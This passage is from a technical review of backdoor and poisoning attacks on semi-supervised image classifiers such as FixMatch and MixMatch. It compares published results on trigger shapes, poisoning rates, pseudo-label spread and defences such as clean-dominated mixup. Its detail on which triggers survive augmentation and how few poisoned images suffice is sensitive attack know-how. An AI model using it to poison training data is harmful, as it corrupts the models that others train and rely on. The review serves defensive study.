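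Shejwalkar and colleagues also compared the unlabeled loss on poisoned and clean images over 100,000 steps of FixMatch and found the two very similar. This result fits the proposed mechanism less well. If the trigger becomes strong evidence for the target class and survives the strong view, poisoned images should become easier to classify than clean ones, and their loss should fall lower. The researchers think that strong distortions keep the two losses about the same. The poisoned curve also averages very few images, so noise could obscure a modest gap. In either case, watching the loss probably won't reveal the attack to a trainer.

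### A label that spreads without a trigger

Carlini's earlier attack has no trigger, but it shows more directly how one pseudo-label can lead to another. The attacker picks an image to have misclassified and a labeled image from the wrong class they want the model to assign it. They then add a series of blends of the two images to the unlabeled set, each a little closer to the first image than the one before.

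Carlini saved the model's predictions after every epoch (a fixed block of training) of one FixMatch run on CIFAR-10. At the start, the model gave each image in the chain about a 10% probability of being in the desired class, the same as guessing among ten classes. After about ten epochs, it had learned the labeled image at the start of the chain. The label then spread along the blends in order and began to reach the chosen image around epoch 80. By the end of training, the model gave every image in the chain the desired label.

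One run could have followed this order by accident, but Carlini also changed the chain and observed where the label stopped. He compared different spacings with the same number of blends, about 50 in the smallest attacks, and tried each spacing eight times:

- When he placed few blends near the chosen image, the label usually spread about 90% of the way and then stopped. None of the eight attacks succeeded.
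- When he placed few blends near the labeled image, the label usually stalled at the beginning. If it got a quarter of the way, it always reached the end. Three of the eight attacks succeeded.
- With blends along the whole chain and somewhat more near the labeled image, seven of the eight attacks succeeded.

Since a gap in the chain stops the label at that gap, the label must really be passing from one image to the next.

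Another of Carlini's experiments shows how much depends on the first confident prediction. He started the chain from an image that belonged to the desired class but was not in the labeled set. Both ends of the chain still ended up with the same label, but it was usually neither the desired class nor the chosen image's true class. A blend in the middle had happened to pass the confidence threshold first, and its label had spread in both directions.

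The comparison with backdoors is limited because each image in Carlini's chain resembles only its neighbors, so the label spreads step by step. Poisoned images with a trigger all share the same pattern, so a stronger link affects all of them at once, which may be why Connor and Emanuele saw them switch together.

Shejwalkar and colleagues tried to combine the two ideas. They built chains of images, 100 images in all, that ran from ordinary target-class images to copies with a strong trigger. Every image got the target label, as intended, but attack success was still not high. They suspect that many of the images contributed little to learning the trigger, which would make sense where the trigger was faint. To produce a backdoor, then, the images must get the target label and the model must also learn from the trigger while it trains on that label.

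### How many poisoned images an attack needs

The two backdoor studies seem to disagree about the effect of adding more poisoned images. Connor and Emanuele poisoned between 0.08% and 5% of the training set, or 40 to 2,500 images. The attack failed below 0.6%. Above that, its success rate rose and then leveled off. At 5%, half of the training images in the target class carried the trigger.

Shejwalkar and colleagues tried poisoning rates from 0.1% to 0.5%, or 50 to 250 images on CIFAR-10. Their attack succeeded more than 60% of the time at rates between 0.2% and 0.4%, and was weaker at lower and higher rates.

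| | Connor and Emanuele | Shejwalkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Pattern in the four corners | Faint grid over the whole image |
| Other changes to the images | Altered at 8/255 | None |
| Labeled CIFAR-10 images (FixMatch) | 250 | 100 |
| FixMatch steps in this test | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Rates tested | 0.08% to 5% | 0.1% to 0.5% |
| Result | Fails below 0.6%, then rises and levels off | Best at 0.2% to 0.4%, weaker above and below |

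The leveling off and the decline occur at different rates, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. Shejwalkar and colleagues stopped testing at 0.5%, and Connor and Emanuele's attack did not work until 0.6%. The results conflict only between 0.2% and 0.4%, where the first attack succeeds and the second fails.

Run length cannot explain this conflict. In Connor and Emanuele's longer runs, the nearly 300 poisoned images appeared about six times as often in total as the 100 images did in the 50,000-step runs, yet the attack still failed. The corner trigger and the alteration at 8/255 are more likely reasons. Altered images are harder to recognize, so a small batch of them may contain too few clear ones for the model to start linking the trigger to the target class. Repeating the test with unaltered images could have checked this, but Connor and Emanuele report results only for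 altered ones.

The decline above 0.4% is harder to judge because Shejwalkar and colleagues stopped these runs after 50,000 steps to save computing time. A single FixMatch run of 200,000 steps took 28 hours on their hardware. If attack success jumps late in training, a slow run stopped that early could look like a failed attack. However, they saw the decline in all three combinations of dataset and algorithm they tested, so a single unlucky run is a less convincing explanation.

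Neither study reports how many runs it used for each poisoning rate. Shejwalkar and colleagues' five-run median is for their main CIFAR-10 results, which used 200,000 steps. Connor and Emanuele acknowledge that a different test, on the number of labeled images, used one run per setting and may reflect natural variation. Such variation would matter even more near a tipping point, where a small difference between runs can determine whether the backdoor forms.

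How often the model sees poisoned images may matter more than how many different ones there are. Shejwalkar and colleagues used fewer distinct images and several copies of each, keeping the total unchanged. Attack success rose from 81.5% to 84.3% for UDA and from 87.9% to 89.1% for FlexMatch. These gains are small enough to be due to chance, and the benefit depended heavily on the number of copies, but the results show that the attack did not need 100 different photographs.

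### Which loss is responsible

The curves show that pseudo-labels can change quickly and together, and they suggest that attack success rises afterwards. Which part of FixMatch causes the jump remains unclear, because the same network produces the pseudo-labels and learns from them, so every curve reflects both losses. Carlini similarly notes that, without changing the training process, he cannot fully separate cause from correlation in his measurements of how images influence one another.

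Ordinary learning might explain the early growth in target labels, because the model is also getting better at recognizing clean horses at that stage and labels a growing share of them "horse". Neither study plots the same curves for the poisoned images with the trigger removed. If those curves rose just as fast, the trigger would not be causing the early growth. The sudden switch of images with confident wrong labels is harder to explain by ordinary learning, but the same comparison would show whether the trigger is responsible.

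Wang and colleagues replaced FixMatch's unlabeled loss, but their result does not isolate one cause. They removed the threshold and the single hard label together, for clean images as well as poisoned ones.

A cleaner experiment would leave the clean images alone and control where the trigger appears in the poisoned ones. FixMatch takes the pseudo-label from the weak view and trains on the strong view, so a researcher can add the trigger to either view separately:

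| Trigger in weak view | Trigger in strong view | What the run would test |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | How the labels change through ordinary learning |
| No | Yes | Whether the model can learn the trigger when the trigger cannot affect the labels |
| Yes | No | Whether a backdoor can form when the trigger is missing from the view used for training |
| Yes | Yes | The normal attack |

If the account in the previous section is right, putting the trigger only in the strong view should produce a weaker backdoor that grows gradually. The model would still learn the trigger from the clear images, but the trigger could not bring the ambiguous ones into training. Putting the trigger only in the weak view should produce little or no backdoor, because the model would almost never train on it directly.

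A related test would record the pseudo-labels from a run without triggers and use them, unchanged, in a run with triggers. This would keep the consistency training but remove the feedback from the trigger to the labels. If attack success still jumped, the feedback could not be the cause. Each version would need several runs, and the researcher should report how many developed a backdoor and at what step, since an average would hide the difference between runs that developed one and runs that didn't.

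## Choosing how pseudo-labels are made and accepted

A trainer can change how a model labels its own data by raising or lowering the confidence threshold, using hard or soft labels, or correcting for classes that the model predicts too often or too rarely. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from attacks on whole algorithms, which differ in several of them at once.

Shejwalkar and colleagues made the widest comparison, attacking five methods on CIFAR-10, SVHN, STL-10 and CIFAR-100. SVHN contains photographs of house-number digits. STL-10 has ten classes, larger pictures and 100,000 unlabeled images, and CIFAR-100 has 100 classes with 500 training images in each. The table gives attack success, with the attacked model's clean accuracy in parentheses.

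| Method | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 96.8% (92.2%) | 83.7% (93.2%) | 86.2% (86.4%) | 92.8% (71.6%) |
| ReMixMatch | 84.3% (90.6%) | 51.1% (87.6%) | 82.2% (91.2%) | 97.1% (73.1%) |
| UDA | 81.5% (89.6%) | 95.5% (94.9%) | 57.1% (88.6%) | Not tested |
| FixMatch | 88.1% (93.5%) | 97.1% (94.5%) | 92.4% (91.8%) | 91.8% (71.1%) |
| FlexMatch | 87.9% (93.8%) | 50.1% (83.9%) | 49.8% (87.8%) | Not tested |

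On CIFAR-10 every method is above 80%. On SVHN, ReMixMatch and FlexMatch look much safer than FixMatch, but the conditions differ from row to row. On both datasets, MixMatch and ReMixMatch were attacked with a trigger of strength 30 out of 255, and the other methods with one of strength 20. MixMatch was trained with 4,000 labeled CIFAR-10 images, and the others with 100. The attack on UDA used 50 poisoned CIFAR-10 images instead of 100. The figures are medians of five runs for CIFAR-10 and SVHN and three for STL-10, while each CIFAR-100 figure comes from a single run.

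FixMatch and FlexMatch are the easiest pair to compare because they had the same trigger strength, label count and poisoning rate on all three datasets where both appear. UDA had the same settings as them on SVHN and STL-10.

### The height of the threshold

The worked example shows two effects of moving the threshold. It changes which images pass, and it changes how much the model still has to learn from an image when it does. Suppose an image only just passes because of its content, before the trigger has any weight. The strong view halves that content, which leaves the following push on the trigger:

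| Threshold | Logit needed | Push from an image that only just passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.333 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.187 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.091 |

At a threshold of 0.80, the middling airplane, with content 2.0, passes immediately. In the group of 5 easy and 95 middling images, the total push at the start is then about 26, compared with 0.7 at a threshold of 0.95, so the backdoor no longer starts slowly. At 0.99, neither kind of image passes at first, so the trigger gains nothing until the model gets better at recognizing airplanes.

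A high confidence threshold may help only temporarily. By the end of an ordinary FixMatch run, nearly all unlabeled images pass a threshold of 0.95, and many would probably pass 0.99 too.

A low threshold can also work against the attacker. In the earlier example with three easy airplanes and one opposing ship, a threshold of 0.95 drops the ship from the loss once the trigger's weight passes 0.56, and the backdoor grows. With a threshold of 0.80, the ship would stay in the loss until the weight reached 2.11. The weight never gets that high because the pushes balance at about 0.65, so no backdoor forms.

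The effect of the threshold should depend on how many poisoned images get the target label. If nearly all do, a low threshold speeds up the attack. If many get other labels, a low threshold keeps that contradictory evidence in training for longer.

No experiment has turned up that varies only the threshold during a backdoor attack. Shejwalkar and colleagues kept each method's default settings. No backdoor test has turned up either for FreeMatch or SoftMatch, two methods from 2023 that replace the fixed cutoff. FreeMatch adjusts its thresholds as the model's confidence changes, and SoftMatch gives less confident images a smaller weight. Newer work has looked at defenses instead. For example, *Defending Against Repetitive Backdoor Attacks on Semi-Supervised Learning* (Lee, Kao and colleagues, 2025) used five algorithms to test a method for purifying the unlabeled images. Advice about the threshold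 therefore rests on inference, which supports both raising and lowering it, so a trainer has no good security reason yet to change it.

### Hard or soft labels

In the worked example, training on the ambiguous image with an unsharpened soft label lowered the trigger's weight, no matter how large it was. But MixMatch, ReMixMatch and UDA sharpen their soft labels, which removes most of this protection.

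With two classes, sharpening by squaring the probabilities and rescaling them doubles the logit. When the trigger's weight is 4, the model gives the ambiguous image's weak view a probability of 0.953 for airplane, and sharpening raises that to 0.998. The strong view's probability of 0.971 is now below the target, so training pushes the trigger's weight up by 0.027, almost as much as the 0.029 from a hard label.

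The difference is larger at the start. With a sharpened soft label and no threshold, the ambiguous image pushes the weight down by 0.26 when the weight is zero, and pushes it up only once the weight is above 1.5. In FixMatch, the same image contributes nothing until the weight reaches 3.94, where the image passes the threshold as an airplane. Sharpened soft labels should therefore make a backdoor harder to start, but once it has started, ambiguous images may begin to reinforce it sooner.

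For one target class, Connor and Emanuele measured 99.6% attack success against FixMatch and 59.5% against UDA. The difference in label type may not be responsible for this gap, because they also found that success varies a lot between target classes, and UDA normally has a lower threshold than FixMatch on CIFAR-10.

The size of the gap also varies in the results of Shejwalkar and colleagues. UDA's attack success was far below FixMatch's on STL-10 but only 1.6 points below it on SVHN. On STL-10, without an attack, UDA recognized the target class 77.5% of the time and FixMatch 86.1%, so UDA may have given fewer poisoned images the right label. MixMatch, which has soft labels and no threshold, had the highest attack success on CIFAR-10, though with a stronger trigger and more labels. A useful test would switch FixMatch from hard to sharpened soft labels and change nothing else.

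### Corrections for individual classes

FlexMatch lowers the threshold for classes with few confident predictions. If the attacker targets a class that the model learns slowly, the poisoned images should start to pass the threshold sooner. The lower threshold may also let more of them in with wrong labels.

Shejwalkar and colleagues describe the opposite effect, in which the trigger makes the model more confident about the target class, so FlexMatch uses fewer of that class's images. They use this to explain why accuracy on the target class fell from 88.8% to 85.8% on STL-10. This explanation seems weak, since 200 poisoned images among 100,000 can barely change the class counts.

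The attack worked equally well against FlexMatch and FixMatch on CIFAR-10, but on SVHN and STL-10 it succeeded about half as often against FlexMatch. Wang and colleagues' results with a second trigger give reason to doubt that FlexMatch's thresholds protected it. That trigger, Freq, was designed for attacks on self-supervised learning. On SVHN, it succeeded 86.4% of the time against FlexMatch, slightly more often than against FixMatch (84.6%).

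Clean accuracy in that FlexMatch run was 94.9%, eleven points higher than in the run where the grid succeeded only 50.1% of the time. Changing the pattern on the 0.2% of images that were poisoned is unlikely to make such a difference by itself, so the grid may have failed partly because that model had trained badly. On STL-10, however, Freq also succeeded less often against FlexMatch (75.8%) than against FixMatch (91.5%), so the thresholds may matter on some datasets.

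ReMixMatch also corrects for classes, using distribution alignment to rescale the model's predictions to match the class proportions in the labeled set. Keeping the target class from growing doesn't block a clean-label attack, because the poisoned images already belong to that class and labeling them correctly doesn't distort the proportions.

Even if all 100 poisoned CIFAR-10 images moved into the target class from elsewhere, that class's share would rise only from 10% to 10.2%. Alignment, which works from class totals, would therefore scale down that class's probability by only about 2%. A much larger attack might trigger a meaningful correction.

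ReMixMatch's low result on SVHN may have more to do with the dataset. SVHN contains unequal numbers of each digit, but the labeled set had the same number of each, so alignment pulled the predictions toward the wrong proportions. FlexMatch could also perform poorly here, because it treats a digit with few confident predictions as one the model has learned poorly, when the digit may just be rare. Without any attack, ReMixMatch and FlexMatch reached 87.6% and 85.4% clean accuracy, while the other three methods reached at least 94.4%.

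This is only a partial explanation, because both models still recognized the target class more than 95% of the time and so had plenty of correct labels for the poisoned images.

### Blending images and labels

Mixup, which MixMatch and ReMixMatch use, blends two images and their labels in the same proportions. If 70% of a blend comes from a poisoned airplane and 30% from a clean ship, the trigger drops to 70% of its strength, and the label becomes 0.7 airplane and 0.3 ship. The trigger is harder to detect, but the label's weight on the target class falls in the same proportion, so ordinary mixup should weaken the trigger without removing its association with that class.

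Shejwalkar and colleagues think this weaker signal is why their attack succeeded less often against ReMixMatch than against FixMatch when they varied the number of CIFAR-10 labels. An attacker may be able to compensate with a stronger trigger. MixMatch also blends its images, but the attack on it with a trigger of 30 out of 255 succeeded 96.8% of the time.

Wang and colleagues changed the method so that it does act on the link between the trigger and the attacker's chosen label. They blend each confidently predicted unlabeled image with a clean labeled image, always giving the labeled image the larger share. A poisoned airplane image then appears mostly under other labels, such as ship, bird or dog.

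Used alone with FixMatch, this cut the grid trigger's attack success on CIFAR-10 from 93.8% to 26.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 94.2% to 93.9%. It was less effective on CIFAR-100, where attack success fell from 91.8% to 53.8%. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because, with more classes, the trigger still occurs much more often with the target class than with any other.

Some arithmetic supports them. Suppose the clean image always makes up 70% of the blend, and its class is random. With ten classes, the average label on a blend containing the trigger is 0.37 for the target class and 0.07 for each of the others, a ratio of about 5. With 100 classes, the values are 0.307 and 0.007, a ratio of about 44.

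### More labeled images

More labels should make the model better at recognizing real content. As noted with the worked example, more poisoned images then pass the threshold, but each one does less to make the model rely on the trigger. Attack success might therefore rise and then fall as the trainer adds labels.

Shejwalkar and colleagues saw that pattern on SVHN. On CIFAR-10 they saw the reverse, with attack success falling at first and then rising. They don't explain either pattern. The SVHN tests used 50 to 500 labels for FixMatch and 100 to 1,000 for MixMatch (Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr, *Supplementary material for The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*). Attack success stayed above 70% at every label count they tried on either dataset, and it was almost always above 90% for FixMatch.

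Connor and Emanuele's test of label counts used one run per setting, so it does little to clarify how the number of labels affects the attack. But a comparison across papers suggests that a trainer cannot rely on more labels for protection. Wang and colleagues used 4,000 labeled CIFAR-10 images and measured 93.8% attack success against FixMatch. Shejwalkar and colleagues used 100 labeled images, with the same kind of trigger and poisoning rate, and measured 88.1%.

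Starting from a pretrained network also gives the model a head start on real content. As described earlier, it made the model of Wang and colleagues less susceptible to the grid. But Carlini found that it can also help an attacker who knows the starting weights. He began with a model already trained on half of the unlabeled data and used its weights to find an image that closely resembled the one he wanted misclassified but already had the desired label, so the chain of images between them could be very short. The attack succeeded in 8 of 10 trials while poisoning 0.1% of the unlabeled data. A trigger attack has no such chain, so this result is mainly a warning about publicly available starting weights.

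### Which class the attacker chooses

The attacker's choice of target class affects how well the attack works. Shejwalkar and colleagues had less success with bird and cat, the two poorly recognized CIFAR-10 classes mentioned earlier. ReMixMatch showed the same weakness on cat and dog, and FixMatch on the SVHN digits 3 and 5.

If the model gets a third of the poisoned cats wrong, it also learns from those images to associate the trigger with "dog" or "frog". In the worked example, three easy images against one opposing image were enough to start a backdoor, but two against one were not. FixMatch classified 65% of test cats correctly, or nearly two right for each one wrong. This comparison is only approximate, because test accuracy also counts predictions that would not have passed the threshold.

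A class that the model recognizes poorly isn't always safe, though. On CIFAR-100, FixMatch recognized the target class only 49.3% of the time without an attack, yet the attack succeeded 91.8% of the time. The model may have spread its mistakes over so many classes that none of them was a strong alternative to the target class for images with the trigger. The 100 poisoned images also made up a fifth of the target class, compared with a fiftieth on CIFAR-10.

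Two well-recognized classes, frog and ship, also resisted the attack. Shejwalkar and colleagues suspected that the model could learn these classes from the image content alone and so had little to gain from the trigger, but they did not test this. One test would be to make the poisoned frogs harder to recognize and see whether attack success rises.

For most classes, the attack succeeded more than 60% of the time. A trainer who tests only one class for a backdoor could easily pick one of the exceptions.

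### Why better methods can be easier to poison

Carlini found that the more accurate semi-supervised methods were easier to poison. With 250 labeled CIFAR-10 images, his attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against MixMatch, UDA and FixMatch. It rarely succeeded against four older methods that were about 60% accurate.

He then deliberately weakened the three newer methods by using a smaller network and fewer training steps. Their accuracy fell to between 70% and 80%, and attack success fell too. This supports a link between accuracy and attack success, but it doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy, because a shorter run also gives the false label less time to spread along the chain.

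Carlini also found that more labels often protected a model, even though more labels usually make it more accurate. He ran eight attacks at each label count on CIFAR-10:

| Method | 40 labels | 250 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 5 of 8 succeed | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| UDA | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| FixMatch | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

Extra labels did not protect FixMatch, and on SVHN they made little difference to any of the three methods. Each cell covers only eight attacks, so some of the variation is surely chance.

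The two findings are still compatible. A better method raises accuracy by learning more from the same unlabeled images, including the poisoned ones, so the model depends more on data that nobody has checked. Extra labels improve accuracy without this added dependence, because the model has to rely less on labels it predicts itself.

The link between a method's accuracy and its vulnerability partly holds for trigger attacks. A clean-label attack needs the model to label the poisoned images correctly, and a method that labels unlabeled images well will usually do that. On SVHN, the two least accurate methods were also the least vulnerable. But MixMatch was the least accurate method on STL-10 and had the second-highest attack success, and on CIFAR-100 every method tested had attack success above 90% with clean accuracy below 75%.

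The finding about labels carries over much less well to clean-label backdoors, because the attacker there wants the model to give the poisoned images correct pseudo-labels, at least at first. The attacker in Carlini's work wants the model to misclassify one image, which more labels help prevent.

The results for individual classes fit this explanation. In a larger set of 1,600 shortened FixMatch runs, Carlini could get an image classified as a bird or cat about 85% of the time, but as a horse only 25%. For Shejwalkar and colleagues, bird and cat were among the harder targets, and the attack succeeded with horse. The model may easily assign a stray image to a class it confuses with others, but such a class is a poor target for a backdoor trigger.

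The table below sets out what a trainer can expect from each choice. The accuracy comparisons between methods come from models without poisoned data.

| Choice | Expected effect on a backdoor | Evidence | Cost in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | Starts later, perhaps without being prevented | Inference only | Not measured in the backdoor studies |
| Lower threshold | Starts sooner if most pseudo-labels are correct; may stall if many are wrong | Inference only | Not measured in the backdoor studies |
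| Sharpened soft labels | Harder to start, little harder to complete | Mixed: UDA was far less vulnerable than FixMatch in two comparisons and about level in another | UDA was 4.0 points below FixMatch on STL-10 and 0.5 above on SVHN |
| Per-class thresholds | Could go either way | FlexMatch was level with FixMatch on CIFAR-10; SVHN results depended on the trigger or the run | 3.2-point gain on CIFAR-10, 9.1-point loss on SVHN |
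| Balancing predicted classes | Almost none at low poisoning rates | ReMixMatch ranged from 51.1% to 97.1% attack success | Little on CIFAR-10; 6.9 points below FixMatch on SVHN |
| Ordinary mixup | Weaker trigger, but the link remains | MixMatch still reached 96.8% attack success with a stronger trigger | Not measured separately |
| Mixup dominated by clean labeled images | Spreads the trigger over many classes | Attack success fell to 26.7% on CIFAR-10 and 53.8% on CIFAR-100 | 0.3 points on CIFAR-10, 0.7 on CIFAR-100 |
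| More labels | Could go either way | Irregular; attack success stayed above 70% | Usually a gain, but labeling costs money |

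## Choosing augmentations, and which triggers survive them

Augmentations are the random changes that turn one image into a weak view and a strong view. Trainers choose them for accuracy, but the choice also affects backdoors. If a distortion erases the trigger from the strong view, having learned the trigger doesn't help the model in that training step. When the trigger stays visible, training teaches the model to recognize it under that distortion, just as it does with airplanes.

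### Which view shows the trigger

FixMatch draws new augmentations each time it samples an image, so the trigger on a poisoned photograph may survive in both views one time and in neither the next. In the worked example, suppose the trigger's weight has reached 2. The easy airplane, with content 3.5, passes the confidence threshold with or without the trigger. The middling one, with content 2.0, has a weak-view logit of 4.0 if the trigger is visible and 2.0 if it isn't, so it passes only with the trigger.

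| Trigger visible in | Push on the trigger's weight from the easy image | Push from the middling image |
|---|---|---|
| Both views | 0.023 | 0.047 |
| Weak view only | 0 | 0, although the image passes |
| Strong view only | 0.023 | 0, because the image does not pass |
| Neither view | 0 | 0, because the image does not pass |

When only the weak view shows the trigger, the middling image still gets the label "airplane". The model gives the strong view a probability of only 0.73 for airplane, and the resulting update strengthens only the link between the airplane's real features and that label. Because the photograph does show an airplane, this update helps the trainer. With a dirty-label image, the same kind of update would teach the model to classify part of a ship as an airplane.

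When the trigger appears only in the strong view, the pseudo-label depends on the image's content alone. Clear images of airplanes keep strengthening the link between the trigger and the airplane label, but the trigger cannot bring unclear ones into training, so there is no tipping point.

If each view shows the trigger half the time, independently of the other, the easy image trains the model on the trigger in half of its turns and the middling image in only a quarter. Erasing the trigger therefore reduces the effect of the images that strengthen a backdoor more than the effect of those that start it. But it may only delay the attack, because a quarter of the turns for 100 poisoned images in a full FixMatch run is still more than 225,000.

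With an unsharpened soft label, the third case would work against the attacker. The easy image's weak view, without the trigger, has a logit of 3.5. Its strong view, with the trigger, has a logit of 1.75 plus the trigger's weight. Training matches the strong view's logit to the weak view's, so it moves the trigger's weight toward 1.75, and the model learns to give the same answer with and without the trigger. Sharpening the label raises this limit on the weight to 5.25, and a hard label removes it.

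*Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about models trained without labels. Contrastive clustering sorts images into groups by training a model to represent two views of the same image alike. The paper argues that if a trigger survives in both views, the model treats it as part of what they have in common, and the loss that forms the groups then reinforces it. The attack disrupted the grouping of triggered images to a degree that varied by dataset. This supports the idea that surviving in both views helps a trigger, but it doesn't predict attack success in FixMatch, where success means linking the trigger to one chosen class.

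### Why small patches often fail

Connor and Emanuele compared triggers of different sizes in FixMatch on CIFAR-10. A 4×4-pixel patch reached 1.4% attack success, an 8×8-pixel patch reached 94.5%, and their usual trigger in all four corners reached 90.0%.

The smallest patch may do so badly because image shifts often cut off part or all of it. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, so the ordinary shift of up to 12.5% moves them by up to 4 pixels. If a patch sits in one corner and all whole-pixel shifts are equally likely, a 4-by-4 patch leaves the image entirely in 21% of views, and on average only about half of it remains. An 8-by-8 patch always keeps at least a quarter of its area, and on average keeps about three quarters. With a pattern in each corner, any shift leaves at least one pattern whole.

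Size also matters because the larger patch has four times as many pixels, which makes it easier to detect even when nothing covers it. Moving the small patch toward the middle of the picture, where a shift cannot remove it, would help separate the two effects.

Shejwalkar and colleagues also found that small patches failed. They put a pattern of four white squares on target-class images and attacked the same five algorithms. Attack success ranged from 1.1% to 15.3% on CIFAR-10 and reached at most 30.1% on any dataset. They explain that the model labels these images correctly, but Cutout often hides the squares in the strong view.

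Cutout cannot be the whole explanation, because MixMatch trains only on weak views, which don't include Cutout, and the squares still reached just 15.3% against it on CIFAR-10. The small number of poisoned images probably also contributed. Most of these attacks poisoned about 0.2% of the training data, and Connor and Emanuele's own attack failed below 0.6%. The squares' failure at 0.2% therefore doesn't conflict with the success of an 8-by-8 patch in a different experiment.

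A supervised comparison gives clearer evidence that distortions can defeat a patch. The poisoned images in that comparison keep their correct labels, so pseudo-labels are not involved. The table also shows FixMatch results for the same triggers on CIFAR-10, including the grid and an optimized perturbation called Narcissus.

| Trigger | Supervised, without strong distortions | Supervised, with strong distortions | FixMatch |
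|---|---|---|---|
| White squares | 83.4% | 0.0% | 10.1% |
| Faint grid | 99.8% | 88.9% | 88.1% |
| Narcissus | 100.0% | 99.5% | 0.0% |

The squares fell from 83.4% to zero even though Shejwalkar and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training data with them in the supervised runs, 25 times the rate for the other two triggers. They report a similar fall on CIFAR-100, from 75.3% to 0.0%, but the stated 5% rate cannot be right for that dataset, because 5% of CIFAR-100 is 2,500 images and a class contains only 500.

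A larger patch does not guarantee success either. Feng and Li (2023), in *Trojaning semi-supervised learning model via poisoning wild images on the web*, put an 8-by-8 patch on 500 unlabeled CIFAR-10 images of the target class and measured 22.3% attack success against FixMatch, far below the 94.5% for a patch of the same size. They used a different network and 4,000 labeled images, and their target class was ship, one of the classes on which the grid also did relatively badly.

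Feng and Li's patch also sat away from the corner. Suppose Cutout blanks a 16-pixel-wide square placed at random inside the picture. If their stated position refers to the patch's upper-left pixel, the square would touch the patch in about half of the strong views, compared with only 22% for an 8-by-8 patch in the corner. Placing a patch near the middle therefore protects it from shifts but exposes it to more masking.

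### Patterns that cover the whole image

A grid over the whole image largely avoids both problems. A shift of 4 pixels in both directions removes less than a quarter of the grid, and a 16-pixel square covers another quarter, so at least half remains. Because the pattern repeats, the model can learn one small piece of it and find that piece again wherever the strong view leaves part of the image uncovered.

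Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that a trigger should be repetitive as well as large. As evidence, they report that a ramp, a wave and a circular pattern all failed, although each covered the whole image. They say these patterns did not repeat, but they also describe the ramp and the wave as "somewhat repetitive" because a close-up of any part looks much the same. If so, two of the three failures count against their conclusion. They give no success rates for these patterns, so repetition is a sensible explanation for the grid's success but not an established requirement.

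A later analysis gives another reason why a fine repeating pattern might be easy to learn. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, looked for the faint pattern that would stand out most from ordinary photographs. They measured the separation between clean and triggered images as

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the pattern, $\alpha$ is its strength, and $\Sigma$ describes how pixel values in natural images vary together. The separation is large when the pattern changes pixels in a way that natural images rarely do. Neighboring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so under the researchers' assumptions the best pattern alternates between light and dark at every pixel.

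In their simplified model of natural images, the total separation is a sum over single pixels and neighboring pairs. Blanking out a quarter of the picture should then remove only about a quarter of the separation, so the pattern has no single vulnerable spot. But rotating or shearing an image usually mixes neighboring pixels, which may blend the light and dark squares of such a fine checkerboard into gray. A checkerboard with larger squares should lose less.

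Yang and colleagues reached up to 95.72% attack success on CIFAR-10 with 20 poisoned images, using a pattern that changed pixel values by at most 10 out of 255. They attacked supervised learning, where the poisoned images kept their correct labels throughout, so the model learned from all 20 from the first step. In FixMatch, some of the 20 might pass the confidence threshold late or with the wrong label, so the attack could need many more images.

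### Narcissus needs a label

Narcissus is an attack on supervised learning. The attacker trains a separate model, calculates one perturbation that makes this model more confident of the target class, and adds it to target-class images. In supervised learning, it survived strong distortions better than the grid did, as the table above shows. But in semi-supervised learning, Shejwalkar and colleagues measured a success rate of at most 2.2% across all the algorithms and datasets they tested.

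They offer two reasons: strong distortions cut away parts of the perturbation, and even weak distortions stop the poisoned images from getting the target label. The first reason cannot explain much, because supervised training with strong distortions also cuts away parts of the perturbation, and the attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 92.1% on CIFAR-100.

The remaining difference is the label. In the supervised run, an image of a horse keeps the label "horse" however strange the perturbation makes it look. FixMatch has to predict the label, and Shejwalkar and colleagues show three perturbed horses that their model labeled as a deer, a cat and a bird after cropping. The effects of mixed labels like these cancel out, as in the worked example. Connor and Emanuele's most heavily altered images seem to have failed for the same reason.

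A perturbation designed to look like the target class can spoil that class's label because the attacker calculates it on a different model. For a victim model trained on 100 labeled images, the perturbation may be little more than noise on top of the horse.

Three horse examples are weak evidence, and counting the pseudo-labels would have settled the question. A failed variant of the attack is stronger evidence. Shejwalkar and colleagues combined the Narcissus perturbation with their own grid, hoping the perturbation would secure the label and the grid would become the trigger, but the combination failed. The grid works well on its own, so the perturbation must have interfered with it, and the obvious explanation is that it spoiled the labels.

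### When optimized patterns work

An optimized pattern can leave the label intact. Feng and Li trained a network to produce a faint pattern for each image, so that the poisoned image would change a model's weights in nearly the same way as a clear target-class image. The attacker can compute these weight changes on a substitute model, without access to the victim's. The work follows a short conference paper by the same group, *Unlabeled Backdoor Poisoning in Semi-Supervised Learning* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2022).

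With 500 poisoned images on CIFAR-10, this attack reached a 97.1% success rate against FixMatch. Feng and Li also tracked a model's loss on the poisoned images during training, measured against the target label, and found that attack success rose as this loss fell. So this model did learn to assign the target label to the poisoned images, whereas the Narcissus images apparently never received it.

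The conditions were easier than in the Narcissus test. The victim had 4,000 labeled images instead of 100, and the attacker used five times as many poisoned images. Feng and Li call their attacker "zero-knowledge", but in the main experiment they trained the substitute model on CIFAR-10 itself. When they trained it on CIFAR-100 instead, with one class replaced by target-class images, attack success was still 94.3%, so the exact dataset seems to matter little. Repeating both attacks with the same number of labels and poisoned images would show whether the pattern or the setting explains the difference in results.

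The optimized pattern still needed images of the target class. When Feng and Li put it on images from different classes, success fell to 8.8%. They treat 10% as chance, which suggests they count test images of the target class too. In that case, an 8.8% success rate means the attack had no effect, and the 22.3% for their patch slightly overstates its success.

### The dispute over DeHiB

*DeHiB* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2021) tries to plant a backdoor without target-class images. It uses a model to calculate perturbations that make that model mistake images of any class for the target class, then adds a fixed trigger. If the victim's model makes the same mistake, it will give all of these images the target label and learn the trigger. Yan and colleagues report that the attack worked on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

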